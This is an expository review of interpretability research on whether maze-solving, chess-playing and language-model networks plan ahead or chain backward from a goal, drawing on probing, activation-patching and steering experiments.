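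These early networks got worse if they ran for much too long. Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, largely fixed this by feeding the maze back in at every iteration and by training the network to improve its answer from partway through a run. When they erased the network's internal state at 50 iterations, after it had solved the maze, it rebuilt the state and solved the maze again. The repeated step therefore works from the picture, without anything saved from the beginning, but this result doesn't reveal what the step is.

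### Dead-end filling

Dead-end filling needs only a repeated local step. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* states the rule for a recurrent maze network: in each round, discard every cell with only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the goal. In the following maze, S is the start, G is the goal, and lines join neighbouring cells.

```
            f
            |
S - a - b - c - G
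    |   |
    d   g - h
    |   |
    e   i
        |
        j
```

| Round | Cells discarded | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e, f, h, j | Each has one neighbour |
| 2 | d, i | Their outer neighbours have gone |
| 3 | g | Both of its side branches have gone |

No dead ends remain, and the cells left over are S, a, b, c and G, which form the path. The method begins at the tips of the side branches and works inwards, finding the path by removing everything else. It never extends a chain from the start or the goal, and swapping the two would change nothing.

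A probe for filled cells would therefore give neither the forward order (a, b, c) nor the backward order (c, b, a). Moving the goal would change the whole computation from the first step in backward chaining, but not in dead-end filling. With the goal at e, round 1 would still fill f, h and j, along with the old goal. The number of rounds also depends on the side branches. A winding corridor of 100 cells with no branches needs no filling, while a wave from the goal would take about 100 rounds to cross it.

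Dead-end filling fails on mazes with loops. If there were an opening between h and c, the cells b, g, h and c would form a ring, and each would always have at least two neighbours. The filling would leave the whole ring in place, so the answer would include both the direct step from b to c and the detour through g and h.

### How well the trained networks match

The post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a 2023 experiment at FAR AI, an AI safety research organization. The experiment led to later work on Sokoban agents. The researcher retrained Bansal and colleagues' network on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 maze, and plotted its output over 40 iterations. The network appeared to mark dead ends as off the path and extend the marking back along each corridor, passing a junction only after all but one of its branches were marked.

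In this reading, the network also marks the start and the goal as on the path and spreads those marks at the same time. Part of the path would then appear from both ends inwards. Someone who probed only the cells on the path could mistake this for bidirectional search, although the filling of side branches determines where the marks go. The evidence is a picture of one maze, with no intervention to test the reading.

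Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, made a much larger comparison by running Bansal and colleagues' trained network, which they call DT-Net, on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes. They created loops by generating a loop-free maze and then opening each wall with a set probability. DT-Net and dead-end filling gave identical outputs on 98.8% of the mazes.

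Mazes with loops provide most of the evidence, because a loop-free maze has only one path and every correct method gives the same answer. In mazes with loops, DT-Net left the loops in its output, as dead-end filling would. Dead-end filling would even keep a ring at the end of a side corridor, away from every route to the goal, which a search for routes would normally leave out. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations didn't improve its accuracy on mazes with loops, as one would expect if it had no dead ends left to fill.

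DT-Net's match with dead-end filling holds for mazes that start at a dead end, as all its training mazes did. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy on loop-free 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and it fell further as the number of neighbours rose. Dead-end filling would have solved all of these mazes. DT-Net's mistakes were often in or next to the starting cell, and the share of failures stayed about the same in larger mazes. This suggests that the network fails mainly because of how it treats the start, though in some cases it also missed long stretches of the path.

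Knutson and colleagues also tested PI-Net, which Anil and colleagues had trained on the same mazes to iterate until its internal state stops changing. PI-Net's outputs seldom matched dead-end filling exactly. Many looked similar but had pieces missing, especially in large mazes and those with many loops, and Knutson and colleagues judge that PI-Net learned a poorer approximation of the method. However, unusual starts reduced its accuracy less, from 100% to 94% on 9×9 mazes.

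Even a perfect match between outputs would be weaker evidence than a traced mechanism, since a finished answer doesn't show the order of the steps that produced it. Knutson and colleagues similarly distinguish between matching an algorithm's outputs and matching its intermediate steps. They credit a 2023 study by Schwarzschild and others with some evidence of a match in intermediate steps for DT-Net, which is stronger than a match in outputs. Both kinds of match are weaker evidence than the causal tests that Brinkmann and colleagues ran on their tree network.

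Simple dead-end filling stops when no dead ends remain, but DT-Net's internal state can keep changing. After 3,000 iterations, it was still alternating between two states in 79 of 100 mazes of 9×9 pixels and in all 100 of 39×39, even though the network's answers were right. The state must therefore contain more than a fixed record of which cells the network has filled.

### Training on loops and on search steps

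Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net on 9×9 mazes that could contain loops, because each wall had a 1% chance of being open. Overall accuracy rose sharply, but the new networks did worse on larger mazes than the original had. The researchers suggest that the network may have switched to a different kind of method that can handle loops, but they could not identify it.

*When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* tried to control which method recurrent convolutional networks use by training them on the steps of classical search strategies. The networks reproduced the steps on new mazes but generalized less well than networks trained only on final answers. Whichever strategy they had learned, their performance collapsed on mazes with a different layout of connections. A network can therefore produce the right intermediate steps on familiar kinds of maze without having a method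 that works on other kinds.

*NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) changed the recurrent unit and got more reliable results on large mazes. Trained on images 24 pixels wide and tested on images 124 pixels wide, its network solved every maze in all ten training runs. Bansal and colleagues' design averaged 91% and varied widely between runs. For a version that output only the agent's next move, Esteves and colleagues plotted how far each cell's internal state was from its final value. The settled region grew with each iteration, and the network's confidence in the move became high when that region reached the agent. Spreading values from the goal and filling in dead ends could both produce this pattern, so the plot doesn't show which one the network uses.

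### Pruning combined with a wave from the goal

Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a maze solver, CRAM, that was small enough for them to read its method from its weights (*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*). All three work at Prefrontal, in London, and CRAM is their own model. Each open cell in CRAM is either on or off. The model learns 18 energy values, which depend only on the states of a cell and its immediate surroundings, and then searches for the arrangement of on and off cells with the lowest total energy.

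Costs of this kind can express dead-end filling. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a cell that is on has a cost of 1.5, minus 1 for each neighbour that is also on. A cell with one such neighbour has a cost of 0.5 and should switch off, while a cell with two has a cost of −0.5 and should stay on. CRAM starts with every open cell on and keeps the start and goal fixed. With the learned costs, each move of the search switches off one dead end. After 0.13 seconds of training, CRAM solved every test maze in a set of 30×30 mazes with unique paths.

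CRAM's costs are easier to interpret than DT-Net's outputs, but as with DT-Net, the designers influenced the method. They let only nearby cells interact, used the same costs everywhere, and started with all the cells on, which suits a method that removes cells. The training examples were solved mazes and did not show dead ends being filled.

On Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes that contain loops, the same model solved nothing. Choosing between the two sides of a loop requires knowing how far each is from the goal, and CRAM had nowhere to store distances. Hoover and colleagues therefore added a layer that gives each open cell *i* a number *z*_*i* and updates all the numbers together:

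*z*_*i* ← (the sum of *z*_*j* over the open neighbours *j* of *i*, plus 1 if *i* is the goal) / *m*

The learned constant *m* is always greater than 4. In the five-cell corridor with *m* = 5, the goal gets 0.2 on the first update, cell 4 gets 0.04 on the second, and cell 3 gets 0.008 on the third. As in value iteration, the numbers spread one cell per update and shrink with distance from the goal, but each cell adds up its neighbours' numbers instead of taking the largest.

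Once the numbers stop changing, each cell's strongest link points to a neighbour nearer the goal. These links form a tree rooted at the goal, which the original pruning then cuts down to the path. The enlarged model has 29 learned weights and solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes in each of three training runs. Published scores for five recurrent models without this layer range from 74.5% to 89.2%.

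The scores also reflect more than the ability to find a short path. Each maze that Hoover and colleagues examined has at least 512 shortest paths, and an answer counts only if it matches the one that a particular search program would pick. CRAM has weights that can learn how this program chooses among directions. Hoover and colleagues say it is unclear why the larger recurrent models succeed, so it remains open whether any of them learned a wave from the goal by itself.

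In the successful version of CRAM, the designers specified that the goal feeds the new layer. When they instead let the model learn how strongly walls, open cells, the start and the goal should each feed that layer, it failed all 300 attempts on practice mazes.

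## A chess network that passes information from later moves to the first

Unlike a maze solver, a chess program does not receive its goal as part of its input. Checkmate can take many forms, and many good moves achieve something short of it, such as winning a piece. A chess network that plans ahead therefore has no single goal position from which to chain backward.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The search tries out lines of play from the current position, guided by the network's estimates of which moves are promising and who is likely to win. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network's policy without the tree search. The policy gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. A slightly smaller version of the network, playing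 without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Its 64 positions correspond to the squares of the board, and attention can move information between any two of them. The score for a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (its target square). Information computed at other squares must therefore reach one of those two to affect the score. The network was trained on the results of tree searches by an earlier Leela model, so its training rewarded good moves without specifying how to find them.

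### The target square of the third move

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line. They count each side's turn as a move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

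To find positions that probably require look-ahead, the researchers discarded puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. From the rest, they kept only those that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles. Because they were selected this way, they provide little evidence about how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games.

For activation patching, they made one small change to each board, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They chose changes that ruined the best move according to Leela but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. They then patched in the altered board's activations, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the right move fell. (The log odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).)

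The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's target square became important in the middle layers, and the first move's target square mattered most in the late layers. Patching the third move's target in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the remaining squares averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

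One attention head seems to carry much of this information to the first move's target. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target. In the knight puzzle, this is the entry from h4 to g6. Zeroing the entry between the two targets lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

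Other heads carry information onward from the third move. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of that move's target square, except back to the square the piece had left. In 60% of puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what the piece could do after it lands.

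Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move's target, *t*₃, given the first move's target, *t*₁:

Pr(*t*₃ = *y* | *t*₁) = softmax over *y* of (**h**_*y*ᵀ *U*ᵀ*V* **h**_*t*₁ + *c*)

Here **h**_*y* is the list of activations at square *y*, and *U*, *V* and *c* are trained. The probe scores each square by how well its activations match those at the first move's target, much as an attention head does. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. The high accuracy depends partly on the selection of puzzles, because nobody could reliably predict the third move if the opponent had several good replies.

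### Two searches with the same flow

A forward search with value backup would try the knight move, the capture and the rook move, find the checkmate, and pass the result back from h4 to g6. Backward chaining would start from a position with the rook giving mate on h4, then find the capture that must come before it, and then the knight move. Information would flow from h4 to g6 in both cases. The policy's design requires such a flow whichever method the network uses, because the score for the knight move depends on g6 but not directly on h4.

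Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead, but they don't claim that it chains backward, and they acknowledge that they don't know what algorithm it uses. They found no representation of a checkmate position that the computation starts from. The network may not search step by step. It could instead have learned to recognize a whole pattern, such as a knight sacrifice that lets a rook give mate, in which case it would still need information from h4 to check that the pattern applies.

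Further experiments on the knight puzzle could distinguish the two searches:

| Test | Forward expansion with value backup | Backward chaining from mate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for each move after every layer | Knight to g6 appears before rook to h4 | Rook to h4 appears before knight to g6 |
| Probe for moves off the best line | Other legal first moves and their replies appear | Other mating positions and the moves leading to them appear |
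| Corrupt the early representation of the knight move | The representation of the rook move changes too | The representation of the rook move survives |
| Move the knight so that it can't reach g6 | The search never reaches the mate on h4 | The mate on h4 may still appear, but nothing connects it to the current position |

The third test is the most direct. With both methods, the final choice of the first move depends on the third move, but only a forward search needs the first move to find the third.

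The patching results don't show the order in which the network finds the moves, even though the third move's target square matters in earlier layers than the first move's. Patching shows where the network holds information that affects its answer, and the network may have been evaluating a move long before the move's target square became important. The first move's target would matter in late layers under any method, because the policy takes the move's score from that square. The probe's success in a given layer can't show that the network found the third move before the first either, because the probe receives the first move's target as an input.

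### Longer lines and specialized heads

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted puzzles by their target squares. The knight puzzle is labeled "112" because the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another. In a "123" puzzle, all three land on different squares.

The sorting revealed that Jenner and colleagues' averages combine quite different cases. In their filtered puzzles, the first two moves shared a target 83% of the time, compared with 47% before filtering, mainly because the player often sacrifices a piece. Patching L12H12 had a strong effect on 112 puzzles, but no single head had a strong effect on 123 puzzles. Cruz also found other heads that matter for particular kinds of line:

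| Head | Where it matters most |
|---|---|
| L12H12 | 112 puzzles, especially those that end in checkmate |
| L12H17 | Some five-move lines that begin with a sacrifice, mainly without checkmate |
| L13H3 | Some other five-move lines that begin with a sacrifice, with a smaller effect |
| L11H10 and L11H13 | Puzzles in which the first three moves share a target; their role is unclear |

Patching had similar effects at different depths when the moves followed the same pattern of squares. Patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect on 11223 puzzles, a moderate one on 11234 and almost none on 11233. The last three moves of these puzzles follow the patterns 112, 123 and 122 respectively, and patching the third move's target in three-move puzzles gave the same ranking. The ranking held only loosely for the seventh move, where probes on Leela were only slightly better than probes on a random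 network. L12H12 also departed from the rule on some lines, such as 12334.

This regularity suggests that Leela reuses some machinery at different depths rather than memorizing a separate response for each. But either a search or a detector for sacrifices could produce the regularity, and Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's target both to the third move's target and directly to the first's. A head makes all its transfers at once, using the previous layer's output, so information that reaches the third move's target can't continue to the first through the same head. L12H12 therefore doesn't work back through the line one move at a time. In Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network, by contrast, each layer's lookup started from the node that the previous layer had fetched.

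There is also little causal evidence that the network uses the opponent's moves. A step-by-step search in either direction should pass through them, but patching the target square of the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) had little direct effect when that square differed from the player's targets. Probes could read these moves, so the network may use them in a way that patching single squares doesn't reveal. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

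Cruz's probes come closest to showing the order in which moves form. Their accuracy was higher for nearer moves, generally rose through the layers and peaked around layer 13. This pattern would fit a forward search, but distant moves are harder to predict under any method, and even the random network gave higher scores for the first two moves than for later ones. A better comparison would find the layer at which each probe comes close to its own best score.

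Jenner and colleagues followed only one line per puzzle, so their work didn't show whether Leela compares lines. Cruz selected about 600 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Patching the third move's target on one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. This is evidence that future moves on both lines affect the choice, although the reported groups contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each. Cruz excluded puzzles whose best line ended in checkmate, so this comparison can't depend on chaining back from a mate at the end of that line.

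### Solutions that the last layers override

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, so they couldn't say whether look-ahead fails when the answer is wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the same network on puzzles that it fails. They read out a policy after every layer by running the rest of the network with the later layers' contributions set to zero. They found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the right first move was the network's top choice after some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

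These readouts provide some evidence about the order in which the network finds moves. In one forgotten puzzle, a winning rook sacrifice had 72% of the probability after layer 4 and 88% after layer 10, before L12H12 could carry any information back to the move's target square. If the network were chaining backward, it should find the first move last. However, this move captures a piece or pawn and gives check, so a simple preference for forcing moves could explain its high early probability.

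Look-ahead information was still present in the forgotten puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. To test how often the right answer depended on this information, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had indicated look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the L12H12 entry from the third move's target square to the first move's displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 entries instead. Cutting both that single entry and the corresponding one in L13H3 displaced it in 44.4%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds on how often the right answer depended on look-ahead information, since the information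 may also travel by other routes.

The final answer was wrong because the last layers favoured safer moves. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues estimated the direction in layer 13's activations that made the policy favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the other way. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate general set, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than restore answers the network had already found.

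Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safety that usually helps but leads to the wrong move in these positions. The training objective doesn't explain the errors, because when they ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. A future move can influence Leela's calculation without determining its choice, which limits what can be predicted about its play from the 2024 experiments.

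The network's value output also indicates how much look-ahead reaches the current position. On solved puzzles, it estimated a 63.0% chance of winning before the first move and 88.6% after it. Most of this gap arises because the policy leaves some probability on worse moves, and averaging over all its possible moves gives an estimate of 70.4%. A search that had followed the line to its end and fully passed the result back should leave little further gap.

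Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network by approximating its attention and feed-forward parts with more interpretable components. They traced largely separate pathways for different candidate moves, with information gradually collecting on each move's starting and target squares. In one position, the network gave only 28.8% to a queen move that was immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced this preference to excessive weight on defensive considerations around another pawn. A search that began from checkmate should find a mate in one before any longer line, so this result is hard to reconcile with such a search unless the network found the mate and later layers overrode it, as in the forgotten puzzles.

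## Language models that choose the last word of a line and write towards it

The first line of a rhyming couplet partly specifies the endpoint of the second, because it determines the final sound but usually leaves several words to choose from. Language models write from left to right, so a model could start the second line before choosing its last word and look for a rhyme when it gets there. It could also choose the last word before starting the line and write the rest of the line to fit it.

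Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model released in October 2024 by Anthropic, where most of the researchers work. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

### Candidate words at the line break

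Lindsey and colleagues approximated the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million features. Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to something recognizable, such as a word or a sound. They then drew an attribution graph for "rabbit" to show which features raised the activity of others on this prompt. The graph describes the approximation, so they checked its predictions by strengthening and weakening features in Claude itself.

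They had expected to find improvisation, with cues from sound and meaning combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit". Instead, important parts of the graph lay at the line break, the token between the two lines:

1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with it.
2. These activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break.
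3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features promote other features that make the model write "rabbit".

To find out where the choice matters, the researchers weakened the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so weakening them could hardly have worked anywhere else, but adding "green" could have had an effect at any token.

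The candidate word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which are usually active before text such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

They also added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Other lines led less naturally to their endings. For example, the model continued a limerick-like opening about a bot named Claude with "who tried to be helpful and green". The 70% figure counts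 only final words, so it doesn't measure how well the rest of each line fits.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their features missed some of the plans. They present the case as proof that the mechanism exists in this model, and make no claim about how common it is.

### What "backward planning" means here

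Lindsey and colleagues' experiments show that the model represents an ending early and that this representation changes the words leading up to it. They write that the model starts from the planned word and "reasons backwards, creating a plausible transition to get to it", and they describe it more generally as "working backwards from goal states to formulate earlier parts of its response". These descriptions sound like backward chaining, but the experiments do not show that the model does it.

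Later researchers defined planning by these two effects. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call the early appearance of the planned word or rhyme "forward planning" and its influence on the words before it "backward planning". Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use the terms in much the same way in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Neither term refers to a direction of search. A model that chose "rabbit" and then wrote the line from left to right to fit that word would do both kinds of planning without chaining back from "rabbit". "Early choice" and "preparation" are clearer names for the two effects.

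### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues looked for both effects in 23 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and had another language model write 105 first lines for each group.

They changed the planned rhyme by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations. To steer from one rhyme family to another, they used

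*s* = 1.5 × (average activations for the new family − average activations for the old family)

where each average covers 85 first lines. They added *s* in one layer and at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and chose whichever combination worked best for each model.

Given the first line of a couplet, "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, continued with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards words that rhyme with "rain", it tended to write "enduring sun and rain", so steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In all but two of the models, both among the weakest at rhyming, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model had originally produced the correct one.

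To measure preparation, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. For example, they gave it "And stood for years, enduring every" with no sign that it came from a poem. If the earlier words had been chosen to set up the rhyme, the model should still tend to end the line with a word like "trick". All the models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the lines had been written under steering, the models chose words from the new family at close to the same rate, which suggests that steering had changed the preparation as well as the final word. Both effects were stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

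In a second task, the models answered questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart". Steering towards a noun that starts with a consonant made all 23 models write "a" more often and "an" less often. The article comes before the noun, so the planned noun must have influenced the choice of article, unless the steering changed the article directly.

A smaller test on Gemma 3 27B helps to rule out this alternative. When asked how many keys are left after 4 out of 7 are lost, the model normally answers "Now there are 3". Steering it towards questions whose answer is 1 made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When Maar and colleagues supplied the word "is" instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering had changed the planned number as well as the verb. However, this was one of the prompts where steering worked best, and over the whole test it changed the number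 in at most 9% of cases.

The models planned for a sound more than for a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer two of them between the rhyming words "night" and "light", the probability of either word changed by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. A rhyme family only partly specifies the goal, since many endings satisfy it, while "rabbit" in Claude is much closer to a single goal.

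### Reading the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where in the text a model holds the rhyme it uses. They trained linear probes to predict the final word of the second line from activations at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, these probes were much more accurate than probes at the first word of the second line. The difference grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

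They then used activation patching to test whether the models depend on this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in either "fright" or "fear", and the second began "and hoped that". Ma and Rui ran the "fright" prompt but replaced the activations at one token with those from the "fear" prompt. In a successful case, the model rhymed with "fear" instead, writing "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, over five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each.

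| Model | Replaced at the last word (%) | Replaced at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of 14 models to depend much on the line break for the rhyme. In single-layer patching, replacing activations at the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Replacing them at the line break began to work around the same layer, and the effect peaked at 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Patching only what these heads passed between these positions changed the rhyme in 57% of cases.

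In the other large models, a probe can detect the rhyme at the line break, but the information there has almost no effect. Probes can therefore find information that the network doesn't use, at least from that position, which weakens evidence that comes only from probes. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that probes can predict features of a model's future response, and that they do this better for larger models within a family. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no planning.

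### How the two sets of results fit together

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal among their models, while Ma and Rui find a planning site at the line break in only one of theirs. But their measurements largely agree. Maar and colleagues' main results use the best position for each model, which for most was the last word of the first line. They found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2. At the last word, both teams could change the rhyme in models from every family they tested.

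The choice of method doesn't explain the different conclusions either. Steering adds a difference in activations averaged over many lines, while patching substitutes the activations from one other line, but Ma and Rui tried both and got the same results. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in 85–95% of cases between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

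Steering at the two positions gives evidence for different things. The last word of the first line is part of the input and has its own sound, so steering "brick" towards "-ain" is much like giving the model a first line that ends in "pain". That would change the rhyme even if the model improvised and looked back for the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. The line break has no sound, so if steering there changes the rhyme, the model must have copied rhyme information there and used it later.

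A model can prepare for a rhyme without storing it at the line break. It could attend to "brick" before writing each word of the second line and choose words that lead to "trick". Ma and Rui couldn't detect this because they measured only whether the final rhyme changed. Maar and colleagues used a test that can detect it, in which they removed the first line, and found some preparation in every model. So a model such as Qwen3-32B may well have no planning site at the line break and still write towards its rhyme.

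Even Gemma 3 27B doesn't need the line break to plan a rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that the model still planned well when they stopped later words from attending to only the line break or only the last word before it. It failed when they blocked both, so it can evidently get the rhyme from either one.

### Weaker and negative results

Hanna and Ameisen applied a stricter test of preparation to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They strengthened features for a new rhyme at the end of the first line and let the model write the second line. They removed the last word from this second line and from the one the model had written without steering. Then they steered the model towards the new rhyme and had it finish each line. If the model prepares for a rhyme, the line written with steering should suit the new rhyme better than the original line does.

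The largest models reached the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, but they reached it equally often from the original line and from the steered one. Steering changed the words in the middle of the line but did not make them lead up to the new rhyme noticeably better. In the mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen traced, features that mark the approaching end of a line cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line after it has already written most of the second.

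This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' results, which include Qwen3 models, but the tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, and a strong push towards a rhyme could hide a small contribution from the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so only those words could influence the choice. Their comparison was also easier to pass, because a line only had to favour its own rhyme more than chance. A model that prepares only weakly for its rhyme could produce both results.

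Hanna and Ameisen found better evidence in shorter phrases. In Qwen3 14B, a feature for a word such as "night" is active before the model writes "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets. Adding such features to the model while it continued children's stories often made it write the word, but only a few of the continuations were also coherent and led up to the word with a suitable phrase.

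They also found planning one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Features for "accountant" are active before the model writes the article. Removing them made the model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the models' errors. These effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the "accountant" features act largely through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

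Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning for a future word only if it met two conditions. The feature had to promote that word directly, and subtracting it earlier in the text had to change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the future word from the output. No feature met both conditions for this couplet. Features for "habit" began to matter only when the model was about to write "habit", so the model seems to have improvised. But the test can only detect plans for a specific word, so it would miss a plan that contained only the sound.

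On programming tasks, the same model met the conditions in some places but not others. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second element, which has index 1 in Python. Subtracting a feature for "1" early in the line made the model close the bracket instead of writing a comma, and the "1" never appeared. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "1" has no place in the line once the bracket closes. In another task, the earliest "planning" feature was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. The network had done hardly any computation by then, so the feature is unlikely to represent a worked-out plan.

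Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to replicate the Claude result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one four-line prompt, the third line ends with "about" and the fourth, "And found a hidden passage", lacks only its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme and added one for "around" at each token in turn. Intervening at the final token raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, while intervening at any other token barely changed it. A feature that promotes a word just before the model writes it need not involve any plan. The paper originally called the final token a planning site, but in a correction of July 2026 Jacopin renamed it a "commitment site" and reported that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in these models.

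### Conditioning on an endpoint and chaining back from it

The best evidence, from Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a lesser extent Gemma 3 27B, supports the claim that the model settles on a line's ending, or at least its sound, and that this influences the words it writes before it. This could be called endpoint conditioning. Backward chaining is a stronger claim, because the model would also have to derive the intermediate steps from the ending.

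In the carrot couplet, a model that chained backward would start from "rabbit", derive "a starving" as its lead-up, and then derive "was like" as the lead-up to that, all before it wrote "His". A model that only conditioned on the endpoint would have "rabbit" at the line break and use it to choose each word. Both would write the same line from left to right, so the order of writing can't show which method a model used, just as it couldn't for paths that a model writes in reverse.

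The planning observed inside the models looks more like conditioning than backward chaining. The candidates that Lindsey and colleagues describe at Claude's line break are final words, and the comparison features lead directly to the next word, "like". Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect of steering in Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads. Substituting only these heads' steered output reproduced 59–93% of the effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line in the same way from every word of the second, and mostly influence the choice of words near the second line's end. Each word thus seems to use the planned rhyme directly, and researchers have found no intermediate step derived from it.

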